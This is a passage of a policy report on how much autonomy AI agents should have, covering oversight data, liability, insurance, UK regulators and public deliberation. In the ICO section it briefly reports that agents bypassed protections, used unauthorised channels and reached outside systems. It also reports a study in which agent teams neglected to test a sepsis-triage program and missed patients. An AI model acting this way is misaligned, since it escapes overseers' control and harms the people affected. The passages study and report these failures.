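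New Claude Code users let the agent run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

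That is a reasonable interpretation, but the data allow others. Experienced users may set harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. And the reasons for interrupting suggest that users were mostly steering the work. Claude classified the most common reasons for stops on both sides:

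| Why the agent stopped itself | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To collect test results or diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
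| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the study doesn't measure how many dangerous actions users stopped or missed. The higher interruption rate therefore shows that experienced users were paying some attention, but it doesn't show that they were supervising safely.

On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

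The longest uninterrupted runs also got longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before declining somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that the models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. This is limited evidence, because a longer run shows only that a user let the agent continue, whether or not the result was good. Anthropic's internal data offers some further support. Between August and December, Claude's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, though Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.

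Of the tool calls made by customers' agents, 80% appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. An irreversible action is therefore unlikely at any single step but more likely over a long task. If such actions were spread evenly, an agent would take one every 125 steps. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where supervision is hardest.

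All these figures come from one company, and its own model produced many of the labels. Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the true shares with human involvement are probably lower. Claude also could not reliably distinguish real actions from tests, and its labels could not account for reviews that customers carried out elsewhere. Nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering, where people can often check code by running it, whereas a housing officer cannot test a refusal that way. The pattern may not hold in work where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it.

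### Should the law require approval or the ability to intervene?

Based on the study, Anthropic argues that a law requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It says rules should focus on whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene.

Anthropic's later test of human approvers supports the objection to requiring approval for every step, since most of them let a clearly dangerous command through. The February study gives less support to monitoring as the alternative, because it shows that experienced users prefer monitoring but doesn't compare the harm under each approach. Anthropic had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions in both studies.

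The main difficulty with requiring only an ability to intervene is that a regulator can't check it as easily as an approval. An approval leaves a record of who agreed to what and when. The person may have approved carelessly, but a missing record proves a breach. An ability to intervene leaves no record unless someone uses it, so a company could claim that an employee could have stopped the agent when that employee was watching 40 agents at once and would have needed an hour to understand any of them. Shavit and colleagues left open the question of how to evaluate whether oversight is effective and meaningful.

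A regulator could avoid much of this by requiring drills. The company would plant faults, much as the housing office plants wrong payments to test its officers, and record how long its staff took to notice each fault and stop the agent. The rule could then set a maximum loss before the agent stops, which would be more informative than a log full of approvals. The company would need many drills to justify much confidence, though. By the rule of thumb that section three applied to rare disasters, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15% if staff succeeded in all of 20 drills, and about 5% if they succeeded in all of 60.

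Even a well-tested ability to intervene does not help when the harm is complete before anyone can react. Anthropic objects to requiring approval for *every* action, which is compatible with a law that requires it for a few irreversible ones. Monitoring also cannot satisfy a tenant's claim to a human judgement, because an officer who watches a system issue 500 refusals has not decided any of them, even if the officer could have stopped it.

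## Who answers for what the system does

A deployer that monitors an agent instead of approving its actions saves the cost of reviews but lets more errors through. It has a reason to limit the agent if it pays for those errors itself, but if others pay, it will tend to give the agent more autonomy than it should.

### How the bill affects the level of autonomy

The housing office in the earlier example handles 10,000 payments with a 2% error rate. Each error causes an average loss of $400, each review costs $4, and reviewers catch 80% of errors. Suppose the office bears half of each loss, in staff time and money it cannot recover, and the tenant bears the other half, in late fees and emergency borrowing.

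| | Cost to the office | Cost to tenants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, no compensation | $48,000 | $8,000 | $56,000 |
| No review, no compensation | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Review, full compensation | $56,000 | $0 | $56,000 |
| No review, full compensation | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |

Dropping the reviews and letting the agent pay alone saves the office $8,000, but tenants lose another $32,000. With the same agent and reviewers, the office's choice depends on what it owes tenants. If it owes them nothing, it comes out ahead by dropping the reviews. If it has to compensate them in full, dropping the reviews leaves it $24,000 worse off, so it keeps the reviews.

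Real compensation usually falls in between, because many people who suffer a loss never file a claim. With these numbers, the office gains from reviews only if it covers more than a quarter of the tenants' losses. If it covers a fifth, it still does better without reviews, so the duty to compensate does not change how much autonomy the agent gets.

Liability can also make a deployer too cautious. If the office has to compensate tenants for wrong payments but not for late ones, it has a reason to hold back every doubtful application while the rent goes unpaid.

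### At least one accountable party

Shavit and colleagues propose that at least one "human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. The entity can be a person, a company or another legal body, but not an AI system alone. They want somebody to have a reason to make these harms rarer and less severe. The word "direct" excludes wider effects such as job losses, which they discuss separately.

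The principle sets a minimum but doesn't specify who should answer. In the case of the unwanted plane ticket to Japan, each party could blame another, and at worst the blame would fall on a party that could not reasonably have prevented the purchase. Shavit and colleagues want society to agree on baseline practices for each party, so that a party is responsible if it failed to prevent the harm because it didn't follow them. How responsibility is divided would depend on the setting. If a hospital uses a diagnostic agent, more responsibility may fall on the doctor, but if a company sells the agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool, more may fall on the company.

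If everyone follows the baseline practices and the agent still buys the ticket, nobody is at fault, so the user bears the loss and the principle is not met. To meet it, the law would have to make somebody else pay regardless of fault. The deployer is usually a sensible default, since it chooses the tools and approval points and can try to recover the money from the developer by contract. But a small deployer has little power to negotiate with a large developer, and may end up paying for faults in a model it cannot inspect.

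The law firm Macfarlanes' *The rise of AI agents and the impact on human oversight* suggests that responsibility could move towards designers and deployers as agents need less supervision. It compares this to self-driving cars in the UK, where manufacturers take on more responsibility once the car can effectively drive itself. This is fair to users, because an observer at level 5 can do little except press the off-switch. However, it gives deployers a reason to pretend that users have more control than they do. If clicking "approve" moves the loss to the user, a deployer can protect itself with an approval prompt that nobody reads. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so a court should ask whether the user had a realistic chance of catching the error, not just whether they clicked.

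### What UK regulators expect

*Who Owns the Agent?* describes a Canadian case from February 2024 in which an airline argued, in effect, that its chatbot was responsible for the incorrect information it had given a customer. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

UK regulators take a similar view of agents. The Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, covers how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. Loosemore's blog post *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) summarises it as a reminder that the law still applies to agents, especially to the companies that offer them to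 consumers. A deployer that moves an agent from level 2 to level 5 therefore keeps its legal duties, but it may need new ways to meet them because fewer people see what the agent does.

The ICO had made the same point three weeks earlier. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the ICO questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels or reached outside systems such as Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, adds that the enquiries were not penalties and that the ICO had found nobody in breach.

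It is less clear which party holds each duty. Data protection law places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Suppose the housing office's agent checks a tenant's income by searching the tenant's social media. The office never asked for the search, and the developer does not know that the tenant exists. The ICO asked for evidence by 20 November on six themes, including who counts as the controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO will use the answers in the statutory code it is developing on AI and automated decisions.

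A single agent can also fall under several regulators. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) repeats the DRCF's example of a shopping assistant that could raise concerns for all four DRCF regulators at once. Ashurst, another law firm, warns that regulators may have inconsistent expectations, and that consumers may struggle to tell who is responsible when one agent's error spreads to others.

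On 16 November, the four regulators sent ministers the DRCF's (2026) expectations of companies that launch personal agents. According to Loosemore, their letter said that companies' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open". Loosemore complains that the government has published no position on agents that use public services for citizens, where mistakes can have serious consequences. If a tenant's personal agent enters the wrong income on a rent support form, the tenant needs to know whether to seek redress from the agent's provider or the housing office.

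### Liability or rules set in advance

Liability makes somebody pay after harm occurs, while a rule set in advance restricts what the agent may do or how the deployer must supervise it. Liability has two large advantages. It lets the deployer use knowledge that a regulator lacks, such as the fact that most wrong payments go to tenants whose income has just changed. Liability also adapts without anyone rewriting it. If a better model cuts the housing office's error rate from 2% to 0.2%, each $4 review prevents only $0.64 of losses, so an office that bears all the losses will stop reviewing routine payments.

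Liability works only if the victim notices the harm, can prove who caused it, and finds a claim worth the trouble. If an agent overcharges a million customers by $5 each, the total is $5 million, but few people would sue over $5. If an agent wrongly refuses a tenant, the tenant may not know that an agent was involved, and the deployer usually holds the logs that would prove it. Identifiers that link each agent to an accountable party would help trace who is responsible. Compensation also comes too late for a tenant who has already lost a home.

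An advance rule avoids these problems because a regulator can enforce it before anybody is hurt. In November 2026, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which sets expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or make investment decisions for consumers. Such regulation depends on what the agent does, so a company might avoid it by removing the agent's payment tool. The rule would then reduce the range of actions the agent can take without specifying a level of autonomy.

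The drawback is that the rule-maker has to guess. A limit that suits a bank may be pointless for a small shop, and one based on this year's models may be wrong next year. A broad duty is one way to reduce the guesswork. The AI AGENT Act, a draft US bill summarised by Senator Warner's office (2026), would require an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must by law put somebody else's interests first. The duty would exist in advance, but somebody would still have to decide what it means for an agent choosing between two hotels.

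Liability works best for frequent, modest errors with an identifiable victim, such as a wrong payment, while advance rules work best for harms that are irreversible, spread thinly over many people, or too large for the deployer to pay for. Where both apply, following the rules should not be a complete defence to liability, because a deployer that knows of a danger the rules don't cover would then have no financial reason to deal with it.

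### Compulsory insurance

A company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets runs an agent that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. A safeguard that costs $10,000 a year would remove the danger. The expected harm is $50,000 a year, so the safeguard is worth buying. But the firm can lose only its $1 million, so its own expected loss is $1,000 a year, and it saves money by going without the safeguard.

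Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the firm must hold $50 million of cover, an insurer has to charge at least $50,000 a year without the safeguard and could charge far less with it. The insurer in effect sets a price for each level of autonomy, which gives the firm a reason to buy the safeguard. The victims also get paid even if the firm goes bankrupt.

This works only if the insurer can tell safe deployers from reckless ones. If it charges everybody the same premium, the firm will pay it and still skip the safeguard. Insurers price car cover from long records of accidents, but a record of one agent's mistakes may be little help in predicting how its replacement will behave six months later. An insurer could require drills with planted errors, like those described earlier for the housing office, but drills measure common faults far better than the risk of a one-in-1,000 disaster.

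Shared models also make losses harder to insure. If an insurer covers 1,000 such firms and their failures are independent, it can expect about one $50 million claim a year. If the firms all use the same model and one fault affects every copy, it could face $50 billion of claims at once. Ordinary premiums would not cover that, so the insurer would probably cap its cover or exclude such events, and the victims or the state would bear the rest. Insurance therefore extends liability to larger losses, but the largest losses still require hard limits.

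### Legal personhood for agents

Shavit and colleagues mention a more radical proposal from other scholars, which combines compulsory insurance with legal personhood for agents. The agent could then owe compensation, much as a company can. The main attraction is that a victim would always have someone to claim from, even if the deployer had closed down or nobody could tell whether the developer or deployer was at fault.

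The case against holding an AI agent itself liable is stronger than the case for it. An agent has only the money somebody gives it, so a deployer could give each agent $10,000, let it take large risks, and avoid paying for any loss above that amount. Liability would also not deter the agent as it deters the people who run a company, who can lose their jobs or savings. Compulsory insurance that pays victims regardless of fault would offer most of the same protection while keeping a person or company responsible.

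### Responsibility inside a team of agents

An agent cannot pay compensation, but it can still matter which agent has the job of keeping a system safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The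 agents had to choose how far to favour safety over savings.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix it once they noticed. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the gap to about 4 points, so they statistically account for 84% of the original gap. That figure should be treated with some caution because the AI model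 that labelled the behaviours had each run's result in advance, which may have influenced its labels.

The attempts to fix the problem are better evidence because the researchers chose which teams got which fix. Neither mutual review nor telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety reliably helped. In the most reliable fix, the manager wrote a safety document for the whole team and made one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any file. Teams with both scored 32 points higher than ordinary teams, compared with 26 for the lead alone and 15 for the document alone.

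The results were less clear on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Teams did worse there too, by 3 to 17 points, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The researchers tested only Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

The most useful result for deployers is that shared responsibility failed. Coders who stick to their own module are following instructions, which is usually what a deployer wants, so someone has to be assigned to check the whole system. That role needs the power to make changes. But a lead that can change any file can do more than the other coders, so an attacker who hijacks it can do more damage.

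An AI agent serving as a team's safety lead cannot answer to a patient's family. A hospital that used such a team would still need a named person to decide, before the agents start work, how many missed cases the hospital will accept to save money.

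## Giving the public a say in how much autonomy is allowed

A hospital's engineers can work out what it would cost to catch more sepsis cases. Deciding how many missed cases to accept to save money is a value judgement, and technical training gives nobody special authority to make it.

### Which parts of the decision are value judgements

Testing can show how often an agent makes mistakes, how many of them reviewers catch, and what each review costs, but not how much error is acceptable, who should bear the consequences, or which decisions a person should make.

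People easily confuse the two because technical measures often have a value judgement built in. Suppose a bank tests two agents that freeze suspicious payments. In a month, agent A freezes 300 honest payments and misses 10 frauds, while agent B freezes 50 honest payments and misses 40 frauds. B is far better if every error counts equally, with 90 errors to A's 310. A is slightly better if a missed fraud counts as ten times as bad as a frozen honest payment, with a score of 400 to B's 450. An engineer who reports only the number of errors has already decided that freezing one customer's honest payment is as bad as letting another customer be defrauded.

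Users are poor judges of some of these questions because they get most of the benefit. Someone using an agent to book restaurants might let it reserve five tables and cancel four an hour before dinner. The restaurants would lose money and other diners would find every table taken, so they would want the agent to have less freedom. Citizens with no stake in any particular booking may care most about having a rule they would accept whether they were the user, the restaurant or another diner.

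Experts are not a reliable substitute for the public either. The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* reports that 84% of experts expect AI to largely benefit medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of the US public. Similarly, 73% of experts but only 23% of the public expect AI to improve how people do their jobs. These are predictions, so the experts may know more. But the two groups may also mean different things by "benefit", and better information would not remove that disagreement.

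### Why an ordinary poll is not enough

An ordinary poll is the cheapest way to ask the public, but its results depend heavily on the wording. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026, each of which asked the question differently. The share of American adults who thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%.

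People may also want a say without having thought much about the subject. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. Voters from both parties agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI, but they ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about. Few of them are likely to study an agent's permissions unless someone invites them to and makes it worth their time.

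### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample, gives people balanced material and time to discuss it, and then surveys them again. The political scientist James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, devised the method. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how the Lab used it in November 2025 for the Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The steps were as follows:

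1. **Recruitment.** The organisers recruited 503 people, in samples meant to represent the populations of the United States and India.
2. **First survey.** Participants gave their opinions before they had studied the subject.
3. **Briefing.** They received material that set out the options and trade-offs. Outside reviewers checked it for balance and accuracy, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, both non-profits, and academics from two Indian institutions.
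4. **Small groups.** Participants discussed the issues on an AI-assisted online platform.
5. **Expert sessions.** They questioned a panel live. Some of the outside reviewers also served on it.
6. **Second survey.** Participants answered the questions again, and the organisers compared the answers.

Participants, unlike jurors, do not have to agree with each other. Each person completes the final survey alone, which reduces the pressure to go along with a confident speaker, though the discussion may already have swayed them.

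After deliberating, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to riskier uses if the agent had safeguards for privacy or user control, such as requiring approval before an action became final. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also liked agents that adapt to the user's culture, but wanted them to ask about it rather than guess from the user's location or language.

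For medical and financial tasks, this is roughly level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the agent works alone but needs consent at set points.

The Lab's public summary describes these findings in words, without before-and-after percentages, and a full briefing is available on request. Leaving out the percentages is a serious omission because a deliberative poll exists mainly to measure how opinions change. "More open" could describe a rise in support from 30% to 35% or from 30% to 70%, and a regulator should respond very differently to the two.

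### How precise a sample of 503 is

If a share p of a random sample of n people give some answer, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

This is largest when opinion splits evenly. For 503 people, it is then about 4.4 percentage points either way.

The margin of error for each country is wider, at about 6.2 points if half the participants came from each. The summary doesn't give the actual split. With an even split, a gap between the two countries would then have to exceed roughly 9 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

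Changes in support between the two surveys have their own margin of error, which depends on how many people switch. If 20% of the 503 people started supporting a safeguard and 10% stopped supporting it, support would rise by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 4.7 points.

A combined figure for the two countries would also be hard to interpret, because it would depend on how many people the organisers recruited from each. It could hide disagreement between them. Stanford's *Information Technology* page summarises a similar forum on AI-powered wearable devices, with 300 Americans and 250 Indians. The Americans consistently wanted individuals to decide how to use the devices, while the Indians slightly preferred governments to set the rules in public spaces.

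None of these margins accounts for who agrees to take part. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes another national poll in which 1,068 people took a baseline survey and 271 completed the survey after deliberation. The organisers did not invite all 1,068 to deliberate, so these figures do not give a drop-out rate. But people who will give up hours to discuss AI probably differ from those who won't, and weighting the sample by age or sex may not correct for that.

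### What other public exercises add

The Forum is one of several recent attempts to find out what the public wants from AI. They used quite different methods.

| Exercise | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 from the US and India | Deliberated about AI agents |
| Global Dialogues, sixth round | More than 1,000 worldwide | Answered a survey about AI agents |
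| Deliberation on Colorado's AI law, October 2025 | 202 from across the US and 52 from Colorado | Deliberated about specific legal proposals |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 | Helped to draft principles for an AI model |

The Global Dialogues survey most directly concerns autonomy. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, about eight in ten respondents preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if asking made the agents slower. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when the AI makes a mistake. Three quarters of respondents considered automatic refunds for AI's financial mistakes very important.

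This agrees with the Forum's findings but is not fully independent support, because the survey's results fed into the Forum. Neither group could have known about the August 2026 studies of human approval. Eight in ten people wanted agents to ask before acting, but most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. People who want to approve agents' actions may also tire of doing so, as many Claude Code users seem to have done, though programmers are hardly typical of the public.

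The respondents had a reasonable aim, which was to stay in control and recover from errors, but approval is only one way to achieve it. A bank could also delay large payments by a day so that customers can cancel them, or automatically refund customers for its agent's mistakes. The public has more authority over the aim than over the method, which testing can improve.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* reports that the amount of oversight people want also often correlates with whom they trust. About 32% of Asian respondents trusted AI companies, and they had less confidence in governments, while Europeans showed the opposite pattern. So two countries might reasonably choose different levels of autonomy for the same agent. But trust is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is, and a trusting public may accept too much risk.

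The organisers of the Colorado exercise compared participants with control groups of 273 people from across the US and 67 from Colorado, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The Forum's summary doesn't mention these groups, which help separate the effect of deliberation from that of outside events. Suppose a scandal about AI breaks during the deliberation, and support for stricter rules rises from 50% to 60% among participants but also from 50% to 56% among people who did not deliberate. The deliberation would then account for only 4 of the 10 points.

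The control groups are small, though. The margin of error for comparing the final answers of participants and controls is about 9 points for the national groups and 18 for Colorado, so the Colorado comparison could detect only a very large effect. The exercise is also more relevant to automated refusals than to personal assistants, because the law in question covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions, for example about housing or healthcare, and not agents that run errands.

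*Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered 1,000 people to draft a constitution, a list of principles for an AI model. The exercise is mostly of historical interest because it took place before agents were common, so it dealt mainly with how a model should behave in conversation.

Stanford planned another Industry-Wide Forum for 2026, with more companies and a wider range of topics. Its results do not seem to be public as of early December 2026. A Stanford seminar notice mentions a completed "2026" forum but links to the findings from November 2025.

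### The case for asking the public

Siu, associate director of the Stanford lab, argues that a few people inside companies make rules that affect millions. Competitive pressure and blind spots can lead even well-meaning companies to make mistakes. This case contains at least three separate arguments, and each has a reasonable reply.

One argument for giving the public a say is legitimacy, since people have more reason to accept a limit, even one that works against them, if the public had a fair part in setting it. Nobody elected the 503 participants, which is a good reason not to give such a group unlimited power. But the companies' product managers are also unelected, and a random sample at least resembles the people who have to live with the result.

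Another argument is that affected people know things designers don't. Somebody who has appealed against an automated refusal may know that the "speak to a person" button leads to a two-hour queue. But a random sample of the population contains few such people. If 2% of adults receive a benefit, a sample of 503 would include about ten of them, and most would be the only recipient in their small discussion group. Organisers who want this knowledge have to recruit extra people from the affected group and report their answers separately.

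Public input can also act as a check on companies. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* warns that companies may overlook ordinary people's ethical concerns for the sake of competition and profit. Ignoring the public's views is more embarrassing for a company that has asked for them, but this check works only if the public's answer is specific. It is hard for journalists to check whether a company has acted on the finding that people want safeguards. If the Forum had reported that 80% of participants wanted approval for every payment above $50, journalists could check whether PayPal's agents require it.

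### Objections to public participation

Companies have paid for many of these exercises. Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, reviewed projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. A sponsor can influence the result just by choosing the questions. Meta lists the Forum's guiding questions as "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?" Both assume that people will use agents, and the second concerns only users, which leaves out others affected by agents, such as a restaurant owner left with empty tables.

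Some supporters also hope that deliberation will make people more willing to accept agents. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) describes the Stanford forums as a way to move society towards collaboration with AI "rather than resistance or fear". *Understanding AI Adoption*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's page for its July 2026 symposium, likewise includes among its topics the obstacles people face in adopting AI. Wanting people to use a helpful product is reasonable, but a fair consultation has to allow that informed people may resist an agent for good reasons.

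The Forum's organisers can reply that outsiders vetted the briefings. Vetting protects against slanted information, but not against a narrow agenda. It would be better if an independent body chose the questions or participants added their own, and if the organisers published every question and answer.

A related problem is that most people will support "safeguards" if nobody tells them what they would have to give up in return. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, found this problem in 1,000 simulated discussions, in which AI agents representing invented people drafted rules for large groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. To find real disagreement, the researchers had to make them divide a fixed budget between four priorities. Organisers could present people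 with similar trade-offs, for example by asking whether they would accept a two-day wait for a decision in exchange for human review.

Opinions about AI can also become outdated quickly. In the Global Dialogues survey, almost nobody had let an AI system handle their money, so most answers about financial agents came from people who had never used one. Inexperienced people can still learn, which partly addresses this concern. After an earlier Meta forum on chatbots, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) found that the views of users and non-users had generally moved closer together. Shared information may explain this, but so could pressure to conform.

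Organisers can make the results last longer by asking people under what conditions they would allow more autonomy. Answers to "How much would an agent's error rate have to fall before you would let it make payments alone?" remain useful after the error rate changes, whereas answers to "Should an agent need approval to make payments?" depend on how good agents are today. Organisers would still have to repeat the exercise, because people may change their minds once they have experience with agents.

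Finally, a majority can vote for rules that harm a minority. Suppose 10% of a sample belongs to an ethnic group that a face recognition system often misidentifies. If everyone in that group opposes letting the system act alone and 65% of everyone else supports it, the proposal passes with 58.5% support. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, warns that AI's risks are particularly acute for groups that are already minoritised. Legal rights therefore have to limit what any public vote can approve.

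A majority can also impose too much caution. Someone with a severe tremor may find every approval click exhausting and prefer to let an agent shop unsupervised. If the majority requires approval for everyone, that person loses a useful tool, even though the people the rule protects could have kept approval turned on for themselves. A sensible compromise is to let the public set a default that users can change when the risk falls on them. Users should not be able to waive limits that protect other people.

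### Using AI agents to consult people more often

Repeating a deliberative poll every few months would be expensive. Anthis and colleagues tested a cheaper method in which an AI agent interviews someone and then represents them in a discussion with other agents. They asked 746 people to try this and two alternatives. In one, people took part in the discussion themselves, alongside four AI agents. In the other, they gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone.

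Most people preferred to take part themselves, but they liked having a representative more than the single system. On average, representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The direct discussion included no other people, so the study doesn't show how representation compares with a real conversation between citizens.

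The method also gave some people more influence than others. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 further discussions with simulated people, in which the agents divided a budget, and measured how close the final budget came to what each person had wanted. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Influence also varied by model, with agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 having the most and those on Mistral Large the least. In a real consultation, people who write better instructions or can afford a better model might get more of what they want. The organisers could reduce this inequality by giving everyone the same model and message length.

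Replacing participants with AI models looks less promising. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested AI models against a real deliberative poll from 2017, which asked South Koreans whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. For each model, the researchers created 498 agents from participants' age, sex, province, occupation and party, then had them debate in groups of six. Debating did not consistently bring the agents' opinions closer to the real panel's than reasoning alone did. A simulation might help organisers test their questions, but they cannot learn from it what people will think after deliberating, and it gives the public no say.

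### What changed afterwards

The Industry-Wide Forum does not seem to have led to any documented change to a product or law. Neither Stanford's summary nor Meta's mentions one. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the findings underscored the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards. That may be true, but findings that support Cohere's existing priorities give it no reason to change them.

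A change would also be hard to attribute to the Forum. Some agents were already asking for approval of important actions well before November 2025, so a company could present an existing approval feature as its response to the public. To show that the Forum made a difference, a company would need to publish its planned settings before the results came in and its revised settings afterwards.

Other exercises have had clearer effects. In March 2024, Anthropic added a principle about disability rights from its public exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The change was small and had little to do with autonomy. The South Korean poll had a much larger effect. The panel favoured finishing the reactors, and the government went ahead with them even though it had wanted to abandon them. The main difference is that the government had asked the panel about a pending decision and committed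 to respecting the answer.

### Stronger forms of participation

Siu accepts that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create incentives for public deliberation. The mildest option is a duty to respond. The UK government, for example, had two months to reply to the report that the Joint Committee on Human Rights published on 14 September 2026. A similar rule could require a company that sponsors a forum to state which recommendations it will follow, by what date, and why it rejects the others. Complying would take little beyond staff time, but a company could do so with a short, evasive reply. Inviting the same participants back a year later to judge the reply would make evasion more awkward.

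Members of the public could also sit on the body that decides whether an agent may run with more autonomy. This resembles Green's proposal that the public should review an agency's case for using an algorithm before the agency adopts it. The members would need pay, training and access to test results, some of which are confidential. If they cannot discuss the confidential results publicly, the public has to trust their judgement. Two lay members on a panel of nine could be outvoted every time, so they would need some power of their own, such as the right to demand another test.

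Speed would also be a problem. If a review takes six weeks and the developer updates its model every month, the developer will replace each version before the panel finishes reviewing it. The panel could partly avoid this by approving a type of action, such as refunds of up to $100, and a maximum error rate for any version that performs it.

A binding vote gives the public the most power. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both governments and the leading AI companies. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to put community assemblies and global deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. Independence would protect an assembly from pressure but leave it without courts or inspectors, so a company could ignore its decision unless governments agreed to enforce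 it. The members would also not be accountable for a bad decision, since voters could not remove them and victims could not sue them.

Chance also matters more when a sample's vote is binding. Suppose that if everyone had time to study the question, 48% of the population would support letting AI agents refuse insurance claims without human review. A random panel of 503 people would have about an 18% chance of producing a majority in favour. Requiring 55% support would reduce that to less than 0.1%.

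However, a higher threshold favours the default, which is the outcome if the vote fails, and somebody has to choose that default. If insurers need 55% support to introduce the agent, 50% support keeps it out, but if the agent is already in use and opponents need 55% to remove it, the same even split leaves it in place. A company that expects a vote therefore has a reason to launch first, unless the law has already set the default.

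## Requiring disclosure of how autonomous a system is

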